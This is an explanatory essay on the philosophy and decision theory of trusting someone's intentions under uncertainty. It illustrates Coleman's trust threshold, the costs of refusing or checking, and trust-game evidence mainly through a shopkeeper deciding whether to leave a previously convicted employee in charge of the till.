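# Whether practical reasons can justify trusting an agent's intentions when the evidence is inconclusive

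## What it means to trust someone's intentions

To trust someone is to depend on them in a way that leaves one open to betrayal. Philosophers who write about trust mostly ask when it is justified, which is hardest to answer when nobody can yet tell whether the other person means well. Often the decision cannot wait, as when an employer has to fill a post or a patient has to choose a surgeon. People then start to weigh considerations unrelated to the other person's character, such as how much there is to lose, how a refusal would affect the person refused, and whether suspicion would be unfair. Philosophers disagree about whether such considerations can make trust rational, or even obligatory. The same question now arises about AI systems and the companies that build them.

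Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) describes a shopkeeper who discovers that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft and must decide whether to leave him in charge of the till. Holton thought the shopkeeper could decide to trust the employee without first believing him trustworthy, perhaps in the hope of drawing him back into the moral community. The conviction counts against the employee, but it is evidence about his past, and the shopkeeper has to decide before the shop opens tomorrow.

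The shopkeeper's question has three terms: herself, the employee and the till. She might trust the same man to open up on time or to be polite to customers. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 article that drew moral philosophers to the subject, proposed the general form "A trusts B with valued thing C". Some philosophers, later including Holton, have objected that trusting a person outright is no less basic, much as loving someone is not loving them for some task. The three-part form is useful to the shopkeeper because she has to specify what she is putting within the employee's reach. It also shows how much discretion the job involves, since he will give refunds, open the drawer when nobody is looking and decide what to do about a customer who is ten pence short.

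Trust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, involves relying on someone to be both competent and willing to do something. If the till is £20 short on Friday, the employee may have miscounted the money or pocketed it. Training would fix the miscounting. His conviction for theft bears on his willingness, and this second kind of reliance, trust in his intentions, raises the difficulties. Good intentions do not guarantee good conduct. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better, which is untrustworthy even if he meant it kindly.

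### Trust and reliance

The shopkeeper could leave the employee at the till without trusting him. On Holton's account, to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, which one can do despite having doubts. People rely on alarm clocks, the weather and each other's habits in this sense. If the shopkeeper installs a camera over the drawer and counts on the employee's fear of a second conviction, she relies on him, but her attitude to him is much like her attitude to the lock on the door.

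Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the risk each carries. Someone who merely relies on another person risks disappointment, while someone who trusts risks betrayal, and feeling betrayed is the fitting response when that trust is misplaced. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since he never took the walk for their sake. Holton built this distinction into his definition of trust as relying on someone while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they do not. Baier also noticed that people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After a poisoner has tampered with food on the shelves, people still have to eat, and they may go on buying from the same shop because they expect the new security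 guards to frighten poisoners off.

There is less agreement about what makes betrayal possible. Baier held that it is the truster's dependence on the other person's good will. Critics reply that a confidence trickster also depends on his victim's good will, but does not trust the victim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out the view of the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who replaced good will with commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I have no complaint on a day when there are none, unless we had agreed to eat together. Hawley's account fits the shop example well, because the employee has taken on the job of minding the money and the shopkeeper can trust him to do it without supposing that he is fond of her. On either account the truster counts on something in the agent's will, which is why the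 philosopher Karen Jones held that we can trust only things with wills, in a sense of "will" broad enough to include firms, government bodies and artificial agents.

One reason for a shopkeeper who cares only about her money to care about an employee's motives is that they affect how far his good behaviour will extend. If he is honest only because of a camera, he loses that reason when the camera breaks. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, points out that a person who complies because of threats loses the reason to comply on finding a way round them, whereas someone who has accepted another's trust, and sees a reason in it, will tend to stay reliable across a wider range of circumstances.

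Some precautions are incompatible with trust, though. If I trust you to drive straight home but then follow your car the whole way, I have stopped trusting you. Other precautions seem harmless. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager with it. The shopkeeper can presumably still trust her employee if she counts the takings each night, as she would with anyone, but not if she stands behind the employee all day. Nobody has given an exact account of which precautions are compatible with trust.

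### Belief, credence and acceptance

When the shopkeeper hands over the keys, she has some degree of confidence that the employee will leave the money alone. Philosophers call this a credence and represent it as a number between 0 and 1, which in her case might be 0.7.

To believe something is to take it to be true. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes beliefs as the default background of a person's planning, and says that they form and change more or less automatically as evidence comes in. If the shopkeeper believes that the employee is honest, she will draw up the rota and go to the bank without wondering whether he is. If her credence that he is honest is 0.7, she may well suspend judgment, believing neither that he is honest nor that he is dishonest. On the usual view, she cannot simply decide to believe one or the other, just as she cannot decide to believe that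 the shop is on fire.

To accept a proposition is to take it as a premise in one's planning, whether or not one believes it, and a person can do this at will. Soter's example is a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but accepts his innocence in order to conduct the defence. Bratman (1992) stressed that acceptance is neither pretence nor mere supposition. He also stressed that it depends on context, so practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one setting that one would not accept in another. The shopkeeper might accept that the employee is honest when she plans the week's shifts, but not when a friend asks whether to hire him as a bookkeeper.

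Reasons for these attitudes can be epistemic or practical. An epistemic reason bears on whether a belief is true. The shopkeeper has epistemic reasons to believe the employee is honest if the till has balanced for a month, or if the employee mentioned his conviction before anyone asked. A practical reason bears on whether an act or an attitude would be useful, valuable or morally required. If the shopkeeper cannot find anyone else to work Saturdays, he has a practical reason to leave the employee in charge, but this does not make the employee any more likely to be honest.

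*The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi 2008) lists several of the many practical reasons for trusting someone: collective enterprises require trust, it can build the trusted person's self-esteem, it can spare someone's feelings, and the role of parent, teacher or friend may demand it. Yet the paper argues that none of these is a reason for which one trusts a particular person to do a particular thing. On this view, the more someone has to rely on the usefulness of trusting a person, the less she trusts that person. The argument depends on whether trust requires belief, which philosophers dispute.

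### Why evidence about intentions is so often inconclusive

Most of these distinctions would make no difference to the shopkeeper if she could find out what the employee intends. She usually cannot, and more diligence would help only up to a point.

One obstacle to judging someone's intentions is that people can behave well from bad motives. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fair price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anybody else. His customers are served honestly, but this does not show that he acts on principles of honesty, since overcharging in a busy market would be bad for trade. Kant also thought that even the strictest self-examination cannot rule out a hidden impulse of self-love, so asking the employee about his motives might not settle the matter even if he answered sincerely. The shopkeeper does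 not need to know whether the employee meets Kant's standard of acting purely from duty, only whether he would leave the money alone if he could take it safely. But she cannot learn this from a balanced till. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, takes from Bernard Williams a list of four motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, self-interest, valuing cooperation and valuing friendly relations. The till would balance whichever of these motives the employee had.

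A shopkeeper who watches her employee learns less from his till about whether he is honest. Suppose that an honest employee's till balances in 99 weeks out of 100, and that a dishonest employee's till balances in 95 when he is on camera. A balanced till then multiplies the odds that he is honest by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and the shopkeeper's credence rises from 0.70 to 0.71. Now suppose that she only counts the money at the end of the week, without a camera, and that a dishonest employee would leave it alone in half of such weeks. A balanced till then raises her credence from 0.70 to about 0.82. These numbers are invented, but precautions that protect the truster generally also hide what the other person would have done without them.

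The occasion that matters may also come only once. Faulkner illustrates this problem with the Trust Game, a two-player experiment. An investor has, say, £100 and may send any part of it to a trustee. Whatever the investor sends is multiplied by four, and the trustee then decides how much to return, if anything. Over many rounds, a selfish trustee has reason to return money, because otherwise the investor will stop sending it. In a single round between strangers that reason disappears, and an investor who needs a reason to expect a return seems to have none. People mostly cooperate in experiments anyway, which is part of what Faulkner wants to explain. The shopkeeper is better placed than the investor because she sees her employee every day. But how he handles small change over several weeks is a poor guide to what he will do on the Saturday before Christmas, when the drawer is full, or on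 his last shift after he has given notice.

Untrustworthy people have an incentive to imitate trustworthy ones because, as Przepiorka and Diekmann observe in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, they too gain from being trusted. Faulkner compares this to mimicry in butterflies. Monarchs are a bad meal for blue jays and signal this with bright colours, while viceroys are good to eat but have come to look like monarchs. How common such mimics become depends on contingent features of the setting, so Faulkner concludes that nobody can know in advance of experience that most people who appear trustworthy are trustworthy.

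Sometimes a costly signal can sort the two types. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's model, trustees differ in how likely they are to go on dealing with the truster, and an abuse of trust ends the relationship. Let T be what a trustee gets from abusing trust, P what the trustee gets if nobody trusts, R the payoff from each round of honoured trust, and δ the probability of a further round for a trustee with long-term interests. A signal of cost c separates the types if

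T − P < c < R/(1 − δ) − P.

The signal must cost more than someone would gain from a single theft, but less than someone who means to stay would gain from the job. Suppose the employee could either steal £300 once or gain £100 a week from the job, with a 95 per cent chance each week of its continuing. Then, taking P as zero, any cost between £300 and £2,000 would work. An unpaid training course that took £500 worth of his time would be such a signal.

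The course, however, would show that he has a stake in keeping the job, and Kant's merchant would have signed up for it too. Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the model in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. The chance to send signals did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. They attribute this to the large share of short-term trustees who honoured trust anyway, from unselfish motives. The signal would have failed to identify these people, even though their intentions were good.

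### Three questions about the shopkeeper

Someone who asks whether the shopkeeper should trust her employee may mean one of three things. The first is whether she should rely on him, for instance by leaving him alone with the till. This is a question about what to do, so practical reasons plainly bear on it. The second is whether she should believe that he means to be honest, which on the usual view depends on her evidence. The third is whether she owes him that belief, so that she would wrong him by withholding it even if she treated him exactly as she would treat anyone else.

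People easily confuse these, especially when they are close to each other. Simpson gives the case of a friend who says she has been falsely accused, despite strong evidence against her. Loyalty might call for standing by her in public or for actually believing her, and these are different demands. Simpson holds that trust should normally follow the evidence, though he allows for a kind of trust that goes beyond it.

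The shopkeeper can answer the three questions in almost any combination. She might rely on the employee without believing he is honest, because the drawer never holds more than £80 and closing on Saturdays would cost her far more. After a year of balanced tills, she might believe he is honest but still keep him away from the cash, because her insurer will not cover money handled by anyone convicted of theft and one large loss would put her out of business. She might think that an employer owes a man who has served his sentence a fair chance at the work, but that she doesn't owe him any opinion about his character.

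Or she might feel that she does owe him her belief, perhaps because he is an old friend who has given her his word, but find that she cannot believe him. If people cannot believe at will, a duty to believe against one's evidence looks like a duty to do the impossible, so Soter suggests that morality may require acceptance instead in such cases. The shopkeeper could then do what she owes her friend by planning, speaking and acting on the premise that he is honest, while her credence stays at 0.7.

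## How stakes and the costs of error decide when to rely on someone

The shopkeeper has a credence of 0.7 that her employee will leave the money alone, and she has to decide whether to give him the keys. Whether 0.7 is high enough depends on what she would gain if he is honest, what she would lose if he is not, and what she would lose by saying no. These are practical considerations, and she can combine them with her credence in a simple way.

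### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compared placing trust to placing a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, to say that a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship until it received £200,000, and that he needed the money within half an hour. The manager who took the call arranged the payment in a few minutes, without anyone signing anything. Hambros could expect to profit from the shipowner's future business if he repaid, but would lose £200,000 if he did not.

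Let p be the probability that the other person honours the trust, G the truster's gain if he does and L her loss if he betrays it. Relying on him then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. If refusing would leave her exactly where she is, relying is the better choice when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or in other words when

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

This is Coleman's condition. The odds that the other person will behave well have to be greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of good conduct at which relying on someone has a better expected outcome than refusing:

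p > L/(L + G).

Coleman gives no figure for what the shipowner's goodwill was worth to Hambros. If it was £5,000, the threshold was 200,000/205,000, or about 0.976, so the manager had to be almost certain of being repaid. The manager described his decision as an equation with one unknown, whether the loan would work out, and said that a merchant banker lives on his information. In Coleman's view, people deciding whether to trust someone look for information mainly to move their estimate of p as far as possible from the threshold, in either direction, so that a small error in the estimate will not change their decision.

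Large stakes do not raise the threshold by themselves. If the loss and the gain both grow tenfold, their ratio stays the same, and so does the threshold, at least for someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk. Because the threshold depends on this ratio, a truster can make reliance reasonable by reducing the loss, without learning anything new about the other person. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer bales a field of hay for a newcomer he has never met, because rain is coming and the newcomer's baler has broken. He risks an afternoon's work and some damage to his machine, and he limits the damage by driving it himself.

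The shopkeeper can similarly lower her threshold by limiting how much she could lose. Suppose she gains £10 by leaving the employee in charge on a Saturday if he is honest, and loses £90 if he is not. The threshold is 90/100, or 0.9, and her credence of 0.7 is too low. If she empties the drawer so often that it never holds more than £20, the threshold drops to 20/30, or about 0.67, and 0.7 is just enough.

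### What it costs to refuse

Coleman's condition assumes that refusing to trust someone does no harm, but it often does. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As-if trust*, describe a man called Albert whose roof is leaking. The few roofers who do emergency work all have mixed reviews, and they want thousands of pounds in advance for work they promise to finish in two weeks. Albert has little reason to trust any of them, but if he turns them all down, the rain will keep coming in.

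If refusing costs C, its value is −C instead of zero. Relying is then better when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than −C, and the threshold becomes

p > (L − C)/(L + G).

In the shopkeeper's case G is 10 and L is 90. If closing on Saturday costs her nothing, C is 0 and the threshold is 0.9, as before. If she would have to throw away £40 worth of bread, the threshold is 50/100, or 0.5, and she should give him the keys. If closing would cost her £90, the threshold is zero, and she should rely on him however low her opinion of him, because the most she could lose by doing so is also £90.

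At that point the situation is barely one of trust. In Bacharach and his co-authors' formal account of the simplest trust game, the truster must stand to lose by trusting, compared with withholding trust, and to gain if the other person comes through. The other person must also be better off betraying her. When C is as large as L, the truster no longer stands to lose by trusting. MacKenzie and Moore give an example that comes close to this. Miguel's brother wants to borrow money and has a history of not repaying it. Miguel can afford the loan and expects that refusing would damage a relationship he values more than the money, so he lends it. The loan is then close to a gift, and he would be unwise to budget for its repayment.

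The cost of refusing is easy to count twice. Closing the shop would cost the shopkeeper £40. Compared with closing, she loses only £50 by trusting a thief, since she would have been £40 down anyway, and gains £50 by trusting an honest man. With these figures, Coleman's original condition gives the same threshold of 0.5. If the Hambros manager had counted the shipowner's future business both as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing, he would have set his threshold too low.

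The formula also includes only what matters to the truster. The shipowner expected to lose at least £20,000 if his ship stayed in Amsterdam over the weekend, but the bank would not bear that loss. Likewise, the employee may have nowhere else to work if the shopkeeper turns him away. That will affect her threshold if she cares about it, but the formula doesn't determine whether she should.

### Paying to find out

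James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objected that Coleman's model leaves out the alternatives to trust. Someone unwilling to trust can often take out insurance, threaten a penalty, offer a reward or keep watch instead of walking away.

Suppose the shopkeeper can telephone a previous employer who knows for certain whether the man steals. The call and the time it takes cost her 2. If the answer is good she relies on him, and if it is bad she refuses. When her credence is 0.8, the three options have these expected values:

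| | C = 0 | C = 40 | C = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely without checking | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | −40 | −90 |
| Check, then decide | 6 | −2 | −12 |

With C at 0, relying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90, which is −10. Checking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2, which is 6, because she keeps the whole gain from an honest employee and avoids the theft. If she could not make the telephone call, she should refuse, even though there is an 80% chance that the man is honest.

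If the check costs m, it is better than relying outright when (1 − p)(L − C) is greater than m, and better than refusing outright when p(G + C) is greater than m. If refusal is free, the call is therefore her best option at any credence between 0.2 and about 0.98. When C is 90, the call is a waste of money, because she would give him the keys whatever the previous employer told her.

Most real checks miss things. Suppose the previous employer always speaks well of honest staff but also gives half the thieves a good reference, to be rid of them. A good reference then raises the shopkeeper's credence from 0.8 to about 0.89, still below her threshold of 0.9. She would refuse after either a good or a bad reference, so she should not bother to call. With these stakes, a check that costs 2 is worthwhile only if it catches more than two thirds of thieves.

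Unlike taking up a reference, monitoring can change what the employee does. In James's model, a worker shirks if the effort he saves is worth more to him than the discomfort of breaking his word. If the employer monitors him, he also risks losing his wage. Suppose shirking saves him effort worth £20, his wage is £100, and monitoring catches one shirker in ten. Without monitoring, he keeps his word only if he values avoiding the discomfort of breaking it at £20 or more. With monitoring, £10 is enough, because shirking would also lose him £10 on average. Monitored workers are therefore more likely to behave honestly, but, as with the balanced till under the camera, their behaviour is weaker evidence of their motives.

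Checking on someone can have drawbacks beyond the telephone bill. *Trust as a personal resource* (Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues) points out that business partners who distrust each other have to write a contract for every eventuality, while those who trust each other can leave the details until a problem comes up. Its other example is coming out of the shower to find one's partner reading the messages on one's phone. People who discover that somebody distrusts them tend to feel hurt and angry. If the employee would resent the call to his old employer, that resentment counts towards m, and once m exceeds 8 the shopkeeper in the first column of the table does better to refuse. A visible check may also affect p, since *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* (Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, 2009) found that people behave less trustworthily when they see that others expect little of them.

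### Uncertain probabilities and permanent losses

The shopkeeper may doubt that she has the right number for p, but for a single decision with fixed gains and losses, this doubt need not change the value of relying on the employee. Suppose she thinks he comes either from a training scheme whose graduates are all honest or from one where only 60 per cent are, and considers the two equally likely. Her credence that he is honest is the average, 0.8, and relying on him is worth −10, the same as if she were sure that 0.8 was right.

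The doubt does give her more reason to investigate. Knowing which scheme he came from would let her rely on him if it was the better one and refuse otherwise. This would be worth half of 10, or 5, whereas acting on the average means refusing and getting nothing. She should be willing to give up as much as 5 for the information.

Sometimes she cannot settle on an average and might say only that p is between 0.6 and 0.95. If closing the shop would cost her £40, the threshold is 0.5. The whole range lies above it, so she can rely on him without a more precise estimate. If closing is free, the threshold is 0.9, which falls inside the range. Relying on him could then be worth anything from −£30 to £5, and she cannot use the formula to decide until she narrows the range or adopts a further rule for such cases.

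A loss that she cannot recover from has to be counted differently. Suppose each Saturday carries a separate 5 per cent risk of theft. Relying on the employee is then worth £5 a week on average, so if she can absorb the thefts, she can expect to be about £100 better off after 20 weeks. But if the first theft would put her out of business, her chance of still trading after 20 weeks is only about 36 per cent. L is then more than £90, because a theft that closes the shop also costs her everything it would have earned afterwards. If those earnings are worth £500 to her, L is £590, the threshold is about 0.98, and a probability of 0.95 is no longer enough.

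The risk of a permanent loss also favours waiting, because the shopkeeper can usually reverse a refusal next week but cannot undo a ruinous mistake. Suppose her credence is 0.92 and she loses nothing by refusing, so that relying on the employee now is worth 2. If a conclusive reference is due on Monday, waiting for it is in effect another check, worth 9.2 minus whatever she loses in the meantime, and she should wait unless that loss exceeds 7.2. If no reference is coming, waiting leaves her with the same decision and the same evidence. Refusing can be permanent too, because the employee may take another job or Albert's ceiling may come down.

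Some losses are hard to quantify. In the most serious of Coleman's examples, a girl agrees to let a boy from her school walk her home, and he assaults her. Coleman says that the loss, both the experience itself and its psychological effects, was unclear to her beforehand. A formula that requires a value for the loss, L, is of little use to someone in that position.

People also seem to mind a loss more when another person inflicts it. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser in which participants could keep $10 or take a risk that would leave them with either $15 or $8. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the risk if the chance of getting $15 were above 29 per cent. Participants wanted a 37 per cent chance when a lottery decided the outcome, and 54 per cent when it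 depended on whether a stranger would share fairly. They behaved as if being cheated cost them about $3 more than being unlucky. If betrayal really is worse for the truster than bad luck, L should include the difference.

A later attempt by Bohnet and a colleague to repeat the finding succeeded only in part, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning's results conflict with it. They gave students at Cornell University $5 each and told some that they had an 80 per cent chance of doubling it and others a 46 per cent chance. In a lottery, 77.5 per cent of those given the better odds gambled, compared with 28.6 per cent of those given the worse odds. When the odds were instead that a stranger would be honest, they affected the students' choices much less, and at 46 per cent the students were more willing to trust than to gamble. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people would rather avoid situations in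 which someone might betray them, but are reluctant to show distrust once they are in one.

### How trustworthy strangers turn out to be

All these calculations need a value for p, and there is good evidence that people's estimates of it are too low. Most of that evidence comes from a simplified trust game in which the truster has only two options. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer) describes a version in which the experimenter gives a participant $5, which she can keep or hand to an anonymous partner. If she hands it over, it becomes $20, and the partner either returns $10 or keeps everything. They play only once, so a selfish partner has no reason to return anything.

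A participant who hands over her $5 will either gain another $5 or lose what she had, so she should expect to gain only if the chance that her partner will return the money is above 50 per cent. Participants' estimates of that chance were far too low. In one study they averaged 45 per cent, but 79 per cent of partners returned the money. In a second study they averaged 59 per cent, but 90 per cent returned it. A participant in the first study who acted on the average estimate would have kept her $5, although handing it over would have brought her $7.90 on average. Many participants handed over the money at odds they would have turned down in a lottery, apparently because they did not want to insult the other person.

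Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that across many such experiments about three quarters of partners share the money, and that participants underestimate this proportion by about 20 to 30 per cent. They have found the same pattern in the United States and Europe, and among students, older people and children of eight to ten. They also ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and the managers in every seminar underestimated each other by at least 15 per cent.

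These figures are weaker evidence about the shopkeeper's employee than they might seem. The sums are small, and the rate of sharing varies. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's Cornell experiment, only 48 of 77 partners, or 62 per cent, chose to return the money. The experimenters also assign partners at random, whereas people who ask for trust in ordinary life have chosen to ask, and a thief has more reason than most people to apply for a job at a till. Even a reliable figure of 80 per cent would not settle what to do, because the threshold for trusting someone rises from 0.5 when the possible gain and loss are equal to 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain.

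Some evidence suggests that distrust is costly outside the laboratory too. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite long-term studies by Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht in the United States and Germany, in which more trusting people went on to earn more over periods of up to nine years, after allowing for their education, health and earlier income. A more recent study found no significant effect. It is also hard to rule out that some other circumstance made it easier for these people both to trust and to earn more.

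One proposed explanation for the low estimates is that they protect people. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* summarises this idea, which psychologists call error management theory, as "better safe than sorry". If trusting a cheat is worse than missing a chance to cooperate, people may do well to think the worst of strangers. This might explain why people evolved to be suspicious, but it is a poor reason for someone who can calculate to make a low estimate. Coleman's condition already accounts for the greater harm of trusting a cheat by raising the threshold. If a shopkeeper demands a 0.9 probability that an employee is honest because theft would hurt her, and then lowers her estimate from 0.8 to 0.5 for the same reason, she counts that danger twice. She will turn down good employees and pay for checks more often than is in her interest.

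### What distrust keeps people from learning

Another explanation is that people usually find out when they trust someone who cheats them, but usually never find out when they refuse to trust someone who would have been honest. *Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested this explanation in an experiment.

Participants watched 56 short videos of different people and decided after each one whether to trust that person in a trust game. One group was never told whether the people in the videos had shared the money. A second group learned what a person had done only if they chose to trust that person, roughly as happens in ordinary life. A third group always learned what the person had done. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, there were 120 participants, and the stake was €7.50, which grew to €30 if they handed it over. At the start, they estimated that 52 per cent of the people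 in the videos would share, but 80 per cent did.

After the videos, the participants who had learned about everyone raised their estimate to 71 per cent, and over the whole experiment they handed over the money about 70 per cent of the time. The other two groups remained about as suspicious as before. Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that full information made the bias vanish, but the true figure was 80 per cent, which suggests that the bias only shrank, as the original abstract says. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not correct the underestimation.

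One-sided information is not enough to explain why the second group's estimates stayed low. Suppose a participant trusts 29 of the 56 people and finds that 23 of them share. About 80 per cent of the people she trusted were honest, and this should correct her estimate even though she knows nothing about the other 27. It will not do so if she credits her own judgement for the good results and assumes that the people she turned down would have cheated her. On that assumption only 23 of the 56 were honest, or 41 per cent, which seems to confirm her suspicions. For her estimate to stay low, she has to fill the gaps with her suspicions in this way, or else trust so rarely that she has hardly any sample to learn from.

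The sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*, had made a more general argument of this kind. Misplaced distrust is less likely to be corrected than misplaced trust, because the distrustful person avoids the dealings that would show her she was wrong, whereas someone who trusts wrongly gets hurt and tends to learn from it. On this argument, the distrustful person has a reason to rely on people somewhat more than her present estimate of their trustworthiness supports, to test that estimate. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, traced the same pattern over a lifetime, arguing that someone with bad early experiences may trust less and so miss opportunities that would have benefited both sides.

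The argument can change the threshold a great deal when people deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the shopkeeper could employ the man for 20 Saturdays, that an honest man is worth £10 to her each Saturday, and that a thief would take the £90 on the first Saturday and lose his job. If refusing costs her nothing, the threshold for a single Saturday is 0.9, so hiring him for one day is a bad bet at her credence of 0.7. But hiring him for the whole period is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 90, or £113. Since she could gain £200 and lose at most £90, the threshold for giving him a trial is 90/290, about 0.31. If she refuses because the first Saturday looks like a bad bet, she also gives up the later ones and never learns whether she was right.

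Distrust can also survive evidence against it. D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* collects several accounts of how this happens. The philosopher Trudy Govier observed that once people distrust someone, they tend to treat even his good behaviour as misleading. Karen Jones added that distrust can persist in people's habits after they come to believe the other person is trustworthy, and that it can spread from one offender to everyone who resembles him. Her main example is how often police in the United States stop young black men, seeing signs of untrustworthiness when the men are doing nothing at all. More experience will not correct this kind of suspicion, because the suspicious person has already decided what the experience means.

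### An agent that waits for larger stakes

The calculation for the 20 Saturdays assumed that a thief would steal at the first opportunity. A more patient thief would wait, serving customers politely and keeping the till in balance. In that case Govier's suspicious observer has a point, and the truster may learn nothing from trying someone out.

Good conduct is weaker evidence of good intentions the more often a badly intentioned agent would behave just as well. Suppose a truster starts with even odds that an agent has good intentions, assumes that a well-intentioned agent always behaves well, and then sees the agent behave well 20 times. If a badly intentioned agent behaves well 90 per cent of the time, its chance of behaving well on all 20 occasions is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The probability that the agent has good intentions therefore rises to 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 0.89. But if a badly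 intentioned agent always behaves well when the stakes are low, and all 20 occasions were low-stakes, the probability stays at 0.5.

| How often a bad agent behaves well at low stakes | Probability of good intentions after 20 good acts | Good acts needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 0.99 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 21 |
| 99% | 0.55 | 219 |
| 100% | 0.50 | No number is enough |

Gambetta's argument is strongest in the first row of the table. It still works in the second, although the truster has to be patient. It fails in the last row, because a distrustful person who refuses all small dealings misses the gains from them but no evidence about the agent's intentions.

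These are probabilities of good intentions, while the trust threshold applies to the probability of good conduct, and the two can differ for an agent that waits. On the next ordinary occasion, an agent that always behaves well at low stakes will behave well whatever its intentions, so p is 1 and the truster can safely rely on it. On the first occasion when betrayal is worthwhile, p is 0.5. Suppose that on the Saturday before Christmas the shopkeeper stands to gain £100 from an honest employee and to lose £900 to a thief. The threshold is 0.9, the same as on the first Saturday. If she began with even odds that he was honest or a patient thief, she is still at 0.5 after 20 balanced tills. Even if she thinks a thief would have slipped on one till in ten, she has reached only 0.89.

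Whether to expect such patience depends on the agent's situation. A clerk who will leave at the end of the month has little to gain by behaving well for a year, and most petty thieves are probably not so disciplined. CIRANO (2008), a research centre in Montreal, gives the more everyday example of a borrower who repays a bank because she is worried about her reputation. Her record will be excellent as long as her reputation is worth more to her than the money. Insisting that every good act is a trick puts the agent in the last row of the table. This is reasonable for an agent that can tell when the stakes are low and can wait, but unfair to one that has had real opportunities to cheat and has not taken them.

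Raising the stakes gradually has limited value. If the employee leaves £20 alone, then £50, then £100, the shopkeeper learns that £100 is not enough to tempt him, but not what he would do with £900. To find out more, she needs tests that a thief would mistake for his real chance. She might leave a large sum in the drawer, apparently uncounted, while keeping a record of the notes. If a thief would see through half of these tests and steal on the other half, as in the first row of the table, four passes would raise the probability that the employee is not a thief from 0.5 to about 0.94. But each test puts the money at risk unless she can get it back, and it is less informative if the employee suspects that she sets tests.

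### Reliance without belief

When relying on someone has a better expected outcome than refusing or checking, the truster has a good reason to rely on him, but this does not give her a reason to believe that he means well. Suppose a baker and a hardware seller have the same evidence about a man, and each has a credence of 0.7 that he is honest. Neither has time to check him, so each must either give him the keys to her shop or close. The baker's bread will go stale if she closes, so she should give him the keys if her credence is above 0.5. The hardware seller's stock will keep, so she should do so only if hers is above 0.9. At 0.7, then, only the baker should give him the keys. But the two differ only in how long their stock lasts, and it would be strange to conclude that this makes it right for the baker, and not the hardware seller, to believe he is honest.

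MacKenzie and Moore would say that the baker is only acting as if she trusts him. In their view, a person trusts only when she has good enough reasons to think the other trustworthy, and someone who goes ahead without such reasons accepts a surplus risk because the alternatives are worse. Their example is cyclists and pedestrians, who go out among drivers they have good reason to think careless because they would otherwise have to stay at home. Holton would allow that the baker trusts the man if she is ready to feel betrayed if he robs her. On either view, she can rely on him while keeping her credence in line with the evidence.

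A shopkeeper's decision to rely on a man should not change her estimate of how likely he is to be honest, because she will need that estimate again. Suppose closing would cost her £90, and she gives him the keys although she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that he is honest. This is a sound decision, since he can cost her no more than she would lose by staying shut. If she then persuades herself that she must have thought well of him, and raises her estimate to 95 per cent, she will make her next decision badly. The following week she may ask him to take the month's takings to the bank, which she could easily have done herself.

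## Whether to assume the worst when a mistake could be catastrophic

If the employee empties the till, the shopkeeper can call the police, claim on her insurance and reopen. A government that misjudges a rival state may have no such remedies. Some international relations theorists conclude that governments should plan for hostility however friendly a rival appears.

### The argument for planning on hostility

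The best-known defender of this view is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, whose theory is called offensive realism. An earlier realist, Kenneth Waltz, had explained competition between states by assuming that no authority stands above them and that they want to survive. Mearsheimer argues in *Conversations in International Relations* that these two assumptions are not enough. States that knew their neighbours wanted only to survive would have little to fear from them, so the theory must also assume that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. A mistake about those intentions is dangerous because, as *America's Offensive Realism*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, notes, a state in trouble has no higher authority to call for help.

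The assumption about uncertainty needs the most defence. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. Rosato's Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, gives the reasons. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for war against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, which Rosato thinks are all poor. Sharing an ideology did not stop Germany from fighting four other liberal powers in the First World War. States rarely give up many of their weapons, because doing so would leave them exposed. A powerful state's membership of an international institution is weak evidence of its intentions when nobody can force it to obey the rules. Aggressors also have reason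 to look peaceful, and other states may want to seem threatening to deter attack.

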